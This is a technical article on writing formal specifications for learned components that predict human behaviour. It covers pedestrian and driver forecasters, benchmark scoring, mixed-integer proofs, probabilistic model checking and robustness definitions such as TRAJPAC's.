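# Formal specifications for learned components that predict human behaviour

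## What it means to specify a component that predicts people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as required. It starts from a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a component or system must do. Chip designers routinely verify circuits this way, and in the past decade researchers have tried to extend the method to neural networks. Some of these networks predict people. Self-driving cars use them to forecast what pedestrians and drivers will do, some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, and AI developers train reward models to predict which outputs people prefer. These are all human-behaviour predictors, meaning learned components whose output describes what a person will do, say or choose. Verifying them is already difficult at the specification stage, because the correct answer is a human reaction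 that could have been different and that usually happens only once.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification procedure as having three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ. The verifier answers yes or no to whether S satisfies Φ when running in E. If the answer is no, the verifier normally provides a counterexample, an execution in which Φ fails. If the answer is yes, some tools provide a proof.

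A sorting routine fits this scheme well. The environment hardly matters, since any caller may supply any array, and Φ has two clauses. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) gives a contract for sorting that requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the elements of the input, duplicates included. A lemma proves that any two sequences meeting both clauses for the same input are identical. Each input therefore has exactly one correct output, which for 9, 3, 6, 9 is 3, 6, 9, 9. Proofs of this kind have also been completed for production-grade code. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024) completely verified a Java implementation of one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms.

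### The pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at a kerb. A car's sensors follow her for 3.2 seconds, and a forecaster then predicts her next 4.8 seconds. These durations are standard in pedestrian forecasting. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) uses them with a position every 0.4 seconds, which makes eight observed positions and twelve predicted ones. Suppose also that 30% of people in situations like this one step out and 70% wait, although nobody can look up these proportions on a real street.

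The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) defines motion prediction as producing a probability distribution over future states, given the observations. The natural target for the forecaster is therefore the response distribution, which gives the probability of each thing people would do in that situation (here, 30% for crossing and 70% for waiting). One wrong output is enough to show that the sorter is incorrect, but a recording of this pedestrian shows only that she crossed or that she waited. If she crosses, the recording can't refute either a forecaster that gave crossing 30% or one that gave it 90%, because both treated crossing as possible.

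Another difference is that the sorter's Φ refers only to the routine's input and output, whereas a Φ that demands the right probability of crossing refers to a quantity that belongs to E. Engineers seldom write such quantities down. They usually model the environment as nondeterministic, listing what may happen without probabilities and deliberately including more than can really happen. At the kerb, the list contains "steps out" and "waits" but no probability for either, so "the forecaster's 30% is right" has no meaning in such a model. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also expect these over-broad models to produce too many spurious bug reports in city traffic. A probabilistic model of people would supply the missing number, but engineers would have to learn it from data, and they would then be checking the predictor against a second predictor.

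### Three sources of randomness

When a forecaster outputs a 30% chance of crossing, the uncertainty comes from at least three sources, and it is easy to mistake a guarantee about one for a guarantee about another.

Some of the uncertainty lies in the person. Another survey, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), uses nearly the same kerb case, a pedestrian who may cross or carry on along the pavement, to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing predicted. *Trends in Motion Prediction* divides this further into uncertainty about intention (whether she will cross) and about motion (how fast and along what path, once she has decided).

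Some of the uncertainty in a prediction is epistemic, meaning that the model lacks information. The training data may contain few people waiting at similar kerbs, or the inputs may leave out the weather. More or better data can reduce this uncertainty.

Some of the randomness comes from the sampler, because many forecasters draw random trajectories instead of outputting probabilities. If a forecaster has the pedestrian's 30% chance of crossing exactly right and draws 20 trajectories, the number that cross averages six, with a standard deviation of about two. It could easily draw four crossings on one run and eight on the next, though nothing about the pedestrian has changed. *Trends in Motion Prediction* reports that rapid resampling can make predictions oscillate between time steps and degrade the car's planning.

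Whether uncertainty belongs to the person or the model depends partly on what the model can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state and the uncertainty turns out to have been ignorance. The same applies to people at the kerb. Suppose 40% of them are looking at the traffic, and 60% of those cross, while only 10% of the others do. The overall rate is still 30%. A forecaster given only positions should predict 30%, while one whose inputs include faces should predict 60% for people looking at the traffic and 10% for the others. Both forecasters can be right. A specification therefore has to fix the list of inputs, because "situations like this one" has an exact meaning only relative to that list.

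*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine-learning researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" incoherently, confusing a model's predictions with the process that generates the data. A popular formula splits the total entropy of a prediction (a measure of how spread out it is) into an "aleatoric" and an "epistemic" part. The paper shows that, with finite data, the "aleatoric" part is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and it can be far off. Even that remaining uncertainty need not match the real randomness in people, since it is still a property of a model. A theorem about a forecaster's reported uncertainty therefore does not establish how random people's behaviour is.

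### Modes, and how the field scores forecasts

Crossing and waiting are two modes, meaning distinct futures to which a predictor assigns probability. If a crossing pedestrian sets off at once at 1.2 metres per second, an average walking pace, she is 5.76 metres from the kerb after 4.8 seconds. The mean of the 30/70 distribution then puts her 1.7 metres into the road, where almost nobody stands. Forecasters therefore output several trajectories, or a mixture of distributions, instead of one average path.

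*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) gives the matching decomposition of variance into the average scatter around each mode and a term that comes from the distance between modes. At the kerb, the second term is 0.3 × 0.7 × 5.76², or about 7 square metres, which is far larger than any plausible variation in walking pace would produce. The paper warns against reading this decomposition as the split between chance and ignorance. For example, a forecaster that wrongly gives crossing a 10% probability also has a valid decomposition, with a between-mode term of about 3 square metres, and nothing in it reveals the error.

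The usual accuracy measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between two trajectories over all predicted time steps:

ADE = (1/12) × Σ ‖predicted position − actual position‖, summed over the twelve steps.

The ADE between the crossing path and the waiting path is 3.12 metres. ADE compares a single predicted trajectory with the path the person took, so researchers adopted best-of-k scoring for forecasters that produce many trajectories. They draw k trajectories, usually 20, and score only the one closest to the person's actual path. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* calls this the standard protocol.

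It hardly tests the probabilities. The table gives expected scores for forecasters that differ only in the probability they give to crossing at the kerb, where 30% of people actually cross. The scores leave out scatter within each mode.

| Predicted probability of crossing | Best-of-20 ADE | ADE averaged over all samples | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.11 m | 1.06 m | 0.25 |
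| 30% (correct) | 0.00 m | 1.31 m | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.00 m | 1.56 m | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.00 m | 1.81 m | 0.37 |

Whether a forecaster gives the pedestrian a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of crossing, twenty draws will almost always include at least one in which she crosses and one in which she waits, so one of the draws will match whatever she does. A forecaster scores worse only if it gives one of those outcomes almost no probability, or none.

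Experiments on real recordings give the same result. *Social-Implicit* (Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shifted all the samples of several forecasters by 1 and by 10 centimetres, and the best-of-20 scores changed very little or not at all. It also compared two leading forecasters, Trajectron++ and ExpertTraj, whose best-of-20 errors were 0.19 and 0.17 metres. The distance from the true position to the whole predicted distribution, in units of that distribution's own spread, averaged 1.84 for Trajectron++ and 38.4 for ExpertTraj (the latter on only three of the five scenes). ExpertTraj was therefore extremely overconfident, despite its slightly lower best-of-20 error.

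The samples that best-of-k discards can still affect how a car drives. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) describes a pedestrian walking along the pavement and one improbable sample in which she crosses, which can force the vehicle to react. Best-of-k does not penalise that sample. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, object that a planner has to act before anyone knows which sample was best, and they average the error over 20 trials instead. On one standard scene, this change raised the measured error of the forecaster SingularTrajectory from 0.35 metres to 1.47.

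Averaging does not solve the problem, though. In the table's third column, the forecaster that rules out crossing altogether gets the best score, and the correct one comes third. Mohamed and colleagues point out more generally that the mean error fails when the predictions contradict one another, as with a left and a right turn. So the drop that Yin and colleagues report shows that most of the samples lay far from what happened, but not that the probabilities were wrong.

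The last column does identify the correct answer. It uses a variant that *LANet* (2025) takes from a driving benchmark. This variant adds (1 − p)² to the error of the best trajectory, where p is the probability the forecaster gave that trajectory. With two candidate trajectories, the expected penalty is lowest when p matches the true frequency, but this is not generally true with three or more. Even at the kerb, it is true only on average over many pedestrians, because each one either crosses or waits once.

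Some scores, such as the negative log-likelihood, use the whole distribution. The negative log-likelihood is low when the forecaster gave high probability to what happened. *TrajFlow* (2023) considers it of limited use when each real test case has only one true trajectory. *Trends in Motion Prediction* finds that most work rarely checks calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that events a forecaster gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

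### Kinds of property

If the benchmarks do not supply a Φ, the next place to look is among the properties that people already verify on neural networks. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) sorts these properties by meaning, and five of its classes matter for predictors of people.

An input-output relation has the form "for every input x that satisfies P(x), the output y satisfies Q(x, y)". For example, if the pedestrian at the kerb is standing still, no predicted path has her moving faster than a person can run. Such a relation can be completely precise and still leave the 30% figure unresolved.

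Robustness requires that a small change in the input change the output by no more than a stated amount. If a pedestrian's recorded track moves by two centimetres, the predicted chance of crossing must not jump from 30% to 80%. Local robustness requires this around one given input, and global robustness requires it for all inputs. A forecaster can be perfectly robust without being accurate, for example if it predicts a 90% chance of crossing for everybody.

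Semantic invariance requires the same output for inputs that mean the same thing. Inputs that differ only in the colour of a person's coat might qualify, as might inputs that differ only in the map's origin, provided the predicted positions shift with the origin.

Distributional assumptions concern where the inputs come from. Many theoretical guarantees about machine learning hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and Seshia and colleagues treat that premise as something to specify in its own right. In the kerb example, the assumption might be that tomorrow's pedestrians resemble those in last year's recordings.

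System-level properties describe the whole machine. An example for an emergency braking system is G[AV moving ⇒ dist(AV, object) > Δ], which means that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from any object exceeds Δ. The formula includes neither the inputs nor the outputs of any neural network, and some researchers conclude that the predictor needs no specification of its own.

Seshia and colleagues also divide properties by the evidence that can refute them. A single execution can violate a trace property, such as the braking rule. A hyperproperty concerns sets of executions; refuting global robustness, for instance, takes a pair of inputs. The requirement "30% of such people cross, and the forecaster must give 30%" is a probabilistic hyperproperty, since only a large collection of pedestrians can provide evidence for or against it. The closest properties in the paper are statistical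 fairness properties, which compare how often a network gives some output to different groups. An analyst can compute those frequencies for any stated population of inputs because they come from the network's own decisions, whereas the frequency of crossing comes from people's behaviour.

Guarantees for human-behaviour predictors differ widely in how they deal with this, and the word "verified" covers all of them. Four questions separate them.

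1. What is the yardstick for the output? It may be a rule that somebody wrote, the same network's output on a nearby input, a response distribution, the path the pedestrian took, or the gap between her and the car.
2. Which inputs fall under the guarantee? A proof may concern one recorded track, every track within some distance of it, or typical tracks from a stated distribution.
3. Over what does its probability range? "95%" may refer to new pedestrians, to the data that somebody happened to collect, or to the forecaster's own random samples. Some guarantees involve no probability at all.
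4. What must be true of people for it to hold? A bound on predicted speed needs nothing from them. Other guarantees need tomorrow's pedestrians to behave like last year's, including the ones who step out because they saw the car slow down.

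## Proving logical properties of the learned model

Anyone can list a few things that a predictor should never output, such as a pedestrian running at 15 metres per second or a path through a parked lorry, even though nobody can describe everything that pedestrians and drivers do. In one approach to verifying predictors, analysts write rules against such outputs as logical formulas and prove that the learned model obeys them. In a variant for models that output probabilities, the analyst specifies an event, such as a given driver leaving the road, and an algorithm computes the exact probability that the model assigns to it.

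The case for proving properties of a model is strongest for rules that hold whatever people do. For example, a rule about running speed does not depend on how often people actually cross at the kerb. One counterexample is enough to refute such a rule, and a proof covers inputs that no test set contains. A short list of proved rules leaves most behaviour unspecified, but it is still useful because each proof completely rules out one kind of error.

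Learned models do make such errors. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) fitted eight driver models to human driving and ran them on a simulated three-lane highway. The data-driven models crashed and left the road far more often than the rule-based ones. Three of the rule-based models never left the road, and their crash rates were at most 0.06%.

### A rule for a highway predictor

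Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, verified a neural network that predicts motion on a highway. It takes 84 input values, which describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) over two quantities, sideways velocity and forward acceleration. The rule is that whenever there is a vehicle on the left, the mean leftward velocity must stay below a threshold c:

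for every input x with a vehicle on the left, mean leftward velocity(x) ≤ c.

There are infinitely many such inputs, so testing cannot establish this. The proof method, which comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, turns the network into an optimisation problem. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs x = max(0, s). The sum is linear but the maximum is not, so the method replaces the maximum with a binary variable b, which is 0 or 1, and a constant M that is larger than s can ever be in either direction:

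- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ s
- s ≤ bM and s ≥ −(1 − b)M
- x ≤ s + (1 − b)M and x ≤ bM

If b = 1, these constraints force s to be at least 0 and x to equal s. If b = 0, they force s to be at most 0 and x to equal 0, so together they describe the neuron exactly. The constraints for all the neurons, together with constraints that put a vehicle on the left, form a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good commercial solvers exist. The solver searches for the input that gives the largest leftward velocity. When it finishes, it has proved that no input satisfying the constraints gives a larger one.

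The choice of M strongly affects speed, because solvers begin by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, and a large M makes that approximation very loose. The method therefore computes each neuron's range in advance. For example, if s = 2u − v, and u and v both lie between 0 and 1, then s lies between −1 and 2, so M = 2 is enough. If the whole range of s is positive, the neuron needs no binary variable.

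Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and obtained these results on a 12-core machine. The labels appear to give the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

| Network | Largest mean leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
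| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | no maximum found before the time-out | – |
| 4 × 60 | proved never to exceed 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

The solver could prove the 3 m/s limit for the largest network without finding the network's maximum output because a yes-or-no question is easier to answer. It can discard any group of cases once it has shown that none of them exceeds 3 m/s, without finding the worst one.

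The most useful result is probably how much the maxima vary, by a factor of more than four between networks trained on the same data. Cheng and colleagues report that not all of the networks could guarantee the safety property, and they suggest building known rules into the training. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) does this for path planning. It turns a temporal-logic rule into a training penalty and formally proves that the penalty has the right mathematical properties. The proof does not cover the trained network, which may still break the rule on some input and would need a separate check.

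The 3 m/s limit is also very permissive. A highway lane is about 3.6 metres wide, so a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses one in 1.2 seconds, and most lane changes take several times as long.

A bound on the mean is weak in any case. Suppose that the predictor puts 90% of its weight at 0 m/s and 10% at 5 m/s to the left, which would be a violent swerve into the next car. The mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 m/s, almost as low as the best figure in the table. A 3 m/s limit on the mean would allow the predictor to put 60% of its weight on that swerve. Movements to the right can also cancel movements to the left, so a predictor that gives equal probability to a 5 m/s swerve in either direction, and none to anything else, has a mean of zero.

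It is not entirely clear what the proof covers, because Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they handled the mean of the mixture. That mean is the sum of each component's weight times its own mean, and networks usually compute the weights with exponentials. Neither exponentials nor products fit into linear constraints. If Cheng and colleagues limited each component's mean separately, their result is stronger than the rule they state, since a component centred on 5 m/s would then violate the 3 m/s limit however small its weight.

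A better rule would limit the probability of a dangerous velocity, for example to 1%:

Σ wₖ × [1 − Φ((3 − μₖ)/σₖ)] ≤ 0.01,

where wₖ, μₖ and σₖ are the weight, mean and standard deviation of component k, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula catches the 10% swerve, but it is much harder to prove for every input. Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, designed an output layer that keeps distinct futures separate and gives an exact formula for the risk in each. A planner that uses it can see the swerve instead of an average. The risk formula applies to one input at a time, though, so it does not replace a proof over all of them.

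Covering every combination of the 84 input values within their ranges also has a drawback, because some combinations describe traffic that could never occur. The table doesn't show whether the 2.11 m/s maximum comes from a realistic scene. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) describes spurious errors from unrealistic inputs as a general problem and restricts the search to inputs that are sufficiently typical according to a learned density model. This excludes unrealistic inputs, but it can also exclude rare real scenes, such as a car cutting in at close range, and it makes the proof depend on a second learned model.

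Some rules can be written without picking a threshold or knowing anything about drivers. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, consider a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. The network has a fixed number of input slots for detected vehicles, and it must never choose an empty one. A network can satisfy this rule and still follow the wrong car.

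### Describing drivers or instructing them

Cheng and colleagues call their network a motion predictor, but they also write that it "suggests" velocities to the ego vehicle (the self-driving car). The rule about the left lane means something different for a network that predicts motion than for one that suggests velocities.

A rule that the network must never output a swerve into an occupied lane is sensible when the network controls a self-driving car, regardless of how people drive. When the network predicts what a human driver will do, the same rule becomes a false claim about people, because drivers do swerve into occupied lanes, either to avoid debris or because they did not look. A predictor that has been proved to follow the rule will therefore be wrong about some of the most dangerous moments on the road.

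The same ambiguity affects the training data. Cheng and colleagues recommend ensuring that it contains no risky driving. This is a reasonable precaution for a planner, but it removes the evidence of the behaviour that a forecaster most needs to predict. Even the simulated crash rates are open to this objection, because a driver model that never crashes is a slightly inaccurate description of people, although it is a good example to follow.

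An obvious remedy is to derive the rules from behaviour. Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, distinguish traffic rules, which are laws, from traffic norms, which are common driving practices. They wrote formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time, and left the numbers blank. One formula is "at all times, speed < v". An algorithm then finds the tightest value of v that fits the data, which were 556 recorded trips through one intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan. This value can be above the posted limit, since people usually drive somewhat faster than that to keep up with traffic. Another formula sets a minimum speed for a car when the light has been green for long enough and the car is far enough from it.

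A fitted norm describes people better than the law does, but people still sometimes violate it. The tightest speed bound is the speed of the fastest of the 556 recorded trips. If the next trip is no different in kind from those, it has a 1 in 557 chance of being faster than all of them. At a junction with 10,000 cars a day, about 18 a day would break the "rule". Sohani and colleagues accept that some violations are valid human behaviour, so they use a classifier, rather than the formulas themselves, as the boundary of human driving. They generate trajectories that break the formulas, label them non-human and train the classifier to separate them from the recordings. This replaces an exact rule that is sometimes false with an unproven learned boundary, and some of the trajectories labelled non-human may be ones that people drive.

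Proving that a model's predictions stay within physical limits is much safer than proving that they follow norms. No pedestrian runs at 15 metres per second, so a forecaster can rule that speed out without losing accuracy. If people only tend not to do something, an accurate specification has to include a probability.

### Querying a fitted model of a driver

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, included the probabilities in the model and then verified statements about them. Several people drove four courses in a car simulator, producing more than an hour of data. A camera recorded their posture, and a phone app prompted them to answer calls and texts so that some of the driving was distracted.

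The researchers first sorted the recordings into 50 clusters of similar situations, based on the road ahead over the next four seconds (its curvature, obstacles and the car's position in the lane). They then divided each cluster into three by the position of the driver's arms over the past two seconds. For each of the resulting 150 clusters, they collected the driver's steering over the next 1.2 seconds and computed where the car would go at about 60 miles per hour. They used the fraction of these trajectories that ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road as the probability of each outcome.

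Linking the clusters along a stretch of road gives a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The stretch consisted of a straight, a right turn, a left turn and another straight, and there was one version with an obstacle before the first turn and one without. Because the probabilities are estimates, the researchers used a convex Markov chain, in which each state has a whole set of possible transition probabilities. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

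The queries use probabilistic computation tree logic, which adds probabilities to statements about sequences of events. The operator U means "until". For each formula, the verifier computes the highest and lowest probability that the sets allow, once for attentive and once for distracted driving.

| Query | Formula (attentive version) | Results for the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | attentive U unsafe | Lower for attentive than for distracted driving; the obstacle raised it for everyone |
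| P2 | (attentive and not swerving) U final | Plotted for each subject without comment |
| P3 | (attentive and in right lane) U final | Subject 2 often ended up in the left lane; subjects 1 and 3 mostly kept right |
| P4 | (attentive and not braking) U final | Subjects 1 and 2 braked often; subject 3 rarely did |

P1, for example, is the probability that the driver stays attentive until the car leaves the road. In the model, an attentive driver cannot become distracted partway through, and the paper leaves modelling that change for future work.

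Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) present the algorithm in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*. Each time the chain reaches a state, the algorithm picks the probabilities from that state's set that make the outcome most likely for the upper bound, or least likely for the lower bound. Suppose a driver leaves the road in 10% of recordings of a bend, the set runs from 9.5% to 10.5%, and the road has two such bends. The highest probability of leaving the road is then 1 − 0.895², or 19.9%, and the lowest is 1 − 0.905², or 18.1%. Puggelli and colleagues prove that the computation remains feasible for large models.

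The calculation is exact, so the result's validity depends on whether the sets contain the driver's real probabilities. The paper's methods for constructing these sets have serious problems. The simpler one, the interval model, turns an observed frequency p₀ and a "confidence level" CL into a range from CL × p₀ to (2 − CL) × p₀. With p₀ = 10% and CL = 95%, this gives the 9.5% to 10.5% used above. The formula does not include the number of recordings. An hour of driving divided among 150 clusters leaves an average of 24 seconds for each, or twenty separate windows of 1.2 seconds. If the driver left the road in two of twenty windows, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. With a 32% probability at each of the two bends, the chance of leaving the road is 54%, while the verifier would report a worst case of 19.9%.

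The second option, the likelihood model, accepts any probabilities under which the recorded data would be sufficiently likely. This is a standard method, and Sadigh and colleagues prefer it as more statistically accurate. However, their formula for the cut-off appears to be the wrong way round. In the standard method, the chance that the set of accepted probabilities contains the true ones is the value of a chi-squared distribution function at the cut-off. The paper sets the confidence level, CL, equal to one minus that value. Under the printed formula, a set labelled 95% is therefore a 5% confidence region. The paper's results fit this reading, because the worst-case probability of leaving the road falls as CL rises from 60% to 99%, whereas a higher confidence level should widen the set and raise the worst case.

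The model can also rule out behaviour that nobody recorded. Puggelli and colleagues assume that a transition is either possible under all the probabilities in a set or impossible under all of them. In the obstacle-free version of the road, the recorded trajectories on the first straight either stayed in the right lane or drifted off the road. The model therefore assigns zero probability to a change to the left lane there at every confidence level, although drivers often change lanes on empty roads.

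The theorem is about the fitted chain, not the person who drove the simulator. Puggelli and colleagues write that such guarantees are "only as good as the estimated model". Sadigh and colleagues do not compare the computed probabilities with further driving by the same subjects, which would be the natural test. The queries are still a good way to study a model. For example, if P1 had been lower for distracted than for attentive driving, something would probably have been wrong with the model.

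Later researchers have applied the method more widely without closing this gap. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes one project that learned behaviour patterns of insulin-pump users from clinical data and computed their effects on blood glucose, and another that analysed a pharmacy's procedures using error rates derived from expert estimates. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used data from a user study to build a Markov chain of how much autonomy people want their car to have during a journey.

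Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, construct a controller from a driver model. They start with ACT-R, a psychological simulation of human perception and decision-making, and use an algorithm to learn a much smaller, finite-state model from its behaviour. A second tool then treats driving as a game and searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe against every move the small model allows. The guarantee holds if the human behaves as that model does. It may not hold for a real driver, because the small model cannot reproduce ACT-R exactly and ACT-R is itself a theory of people. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing each strategy against the full simulation and using any failures to refine the learned model, but they had not yet done this in their case study.

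### Bounds on the probabilities a network outputs

A Markov chain with 16 states is tiny compared with a modern forecaster. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, formulated the corresponding problem for neural networks. Let φ be a network whose output is a probability distribution, let P₀ be a set of distributions over its inputs, and let ψ be a function that turns an output distribution into a single number. The property to prove is

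for every p₀ in P₀, ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0.

This covers both versions of the highway rule. In the weak version, ψ is the mean leftward velocity minus 3. In the better one, ψ is the probability that this velocity exceeds 3 m/s, minus 0.01. One of the paper's motivating examples is to guarantee, given a model of a pedestrian's uncertain behaviour, that a self-driving car is unlikely to hit her.

To prove such a property, the method looks for an upper bound on ψ. It attaches a penalty function to each layer of the network to split one intractable problem into a series of smaller ones. Any choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound, so the method can search for the choice that gives the lowest bound. If the bound is zero or less, the property holds.

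The experiments used image classifiers, and the guarantees were modest. One task was to recognise images unlike the training data even after an adversary had slightly altered them. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, on which random guessing scores 50%. For the largest network, the guaranteed score rose from 0% with the earlier method to 29%, which was a real advance but still worse than random guessing. Under the strongest attack the researchers tried, the network scored 67%.

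Berrada and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that matter for predictors of human behaviour. Their method requires distributions with bounded support, which rules out normal distributions unless their tails are cut off, and rare events such as a swerve lie in those tails. The guarantees also depend on an accurate model of the uncertainty. If the model of the pedestrian is wrong, the proof can make the car look safer than it is.

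Newer methods compute probabilities more directly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts a procedure that repeatedly divides the input space into smaller regions until it can prove each one safe or unsafe. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to choose better divisions. If regions with 90% of the probability are entirely safe, regions with 6% are entirely unsafe, and the remaining 4% are undecided, the probability of a safe output must lie between 90% and 94%. This probability is over inputs, such as noisy sensor readings, not over what a person might choose to do.

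The tools also need a common language for stating properties. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of the field's standard format had no precise syntax or semantics and could express only a limited range of properties. Their new version formally defines what each query means.

None of this applies to the language models that researchers use to simulate survey respondents, because those models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each token at random. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier for them. Given a prompt and a pass-or-fail test for complete responses, the verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response passes. It explores the most probable responses first and tracks the total probability of those that pass, those that fail and those not yet resolved.

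For example, suppose a prompt describes a voter and asks whether she supports a policy, and the test is whether the answer is "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 35%, with 10% still unexplored, the total probability of "yes" is between 55% and 65%. If 6 of those 10 percentage points turn out to lead to "not sure", the upper bound falls to 59%.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested the method on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text, using five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Compared with a sampling-based verifier, it certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with fewer model runs. They did not apply it to simulated respondents, but it could be used on them when the answers are short. This would remove sampling randomness from the result, since nobody would have to estimate the model's 55% from repeated runs. However, the bounds would describe only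 the model, so they would still be valid if only 40% of real voters like her supported the policy.

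## Requiring stable predictions under small changes in the input

A car's tracking software estimates a pedestrian's position several times a second, and every estimate is slightly wrong. If an error of a few centimetres can change a forecast from "waits" to "crosses", the forecast is unreliable, however well the forecaster scores on clean recordings. Many researchers therefore want forecasters to be robust to errors of this size.

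Stability is a very useful requirement for predictors of human behaviour because testers don't need to know how people behave to check it. Anyone who can run the forecaster can shift a pedestrian's track by 3 centimetres and compare the two predictions.

Even a simple forecaster amplifies small errors. Suppose it takes the pedestrian's last two positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and assumes that she keeps moving at the same speed. If the last position is 3 centimetres too far forward and the one before it is 3 centimetres too far back, it overestimates her speed by 15 centimetres per second. Its prediction for 4.8 seconds ahead is then 75 centimetres too far forward.

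Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, give an example in which changing one person's observed path by less than 5 centimetres made a neural forecaster predict a collision between two people. They note that the best localisation algorithms are off by more than 20 centimetres on average, although random errors usually do less harm than errors an attacker chooses.

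Attacks work on forecasts of cars too. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a self-driving car with another car driving alongside it. Shifting the other car's observed track by at most half a metre raised the average sideways error of the forecast from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, which made the forecast look like a lane change. Under typical planning rules, the self-driving car would then brake at 12 m/s², beyond its normal limit. In *DTP-Attack* (2026), shifts of less than 0.45 metres changed the predicted intention in 41% to 81% of cases.

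Some forecasters resist attacks much better than others, which suggests that engineers can reduce the problem. *STEP* (2025) attacked several forecasters with changes of up to 1 metre. ADAPT's error rose by about 34%, while AutoBot's and Wayformer's rose more than sixfold. Attacks designed against one forecaster often worked on others, so an attacker may not need access to the one in the car.

Ordinary tracking errors also make predictions worse, without any attacker. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) ran forecasters on the output of real tracking software. When one forecaster, VISTA, had been trained on clean tracks, the regions meant to contain the pedestrian 95% of the time did so only 26% of the time on one dataset. Training with simulated tracking errors raised this to 86% and reduced the best-of-20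 error from 1.57 to 0.56 metres. The regions also became almost ten times larger, so part of the improvement came from predicting greater uncertainty.

### Label robustness and pure robustness

*TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into two exact specifications. Both allow every coordinate of every observed position of the pedestrian and her neighbours to move by up to a radius r, and both use a limit s on the average displacement error (ADE).

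- Label robustness: for every such shifted input and every output Y that the forecaster can give for it, ADE(Y, recorded future) ≤ s.
- Pure robustness: for every such shifted input and every output Y, the forecaster can give some output Ŷ for the original input with ADE(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s.

Label robustness requires both accuracy and stability, so a forecaster that is wrong by more than s on the original track fails it even at r = 0. Pure robustness requires only stability and can be checked without the recorded future.

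Neither definition refers to probabilities. Suppose a 3-centimetre shift raises the predicted chance of crossing from 30% to 90%. Crossing and waiting were both possible outputs before the shift, so the forecaster is still purely robust. If its output distribution has normal tails, as many do, every trajectory is a possible output, so pure robustness always holds and label robustness always fails. The definitions are therefore useful only if the analyst ignores rare outputs.

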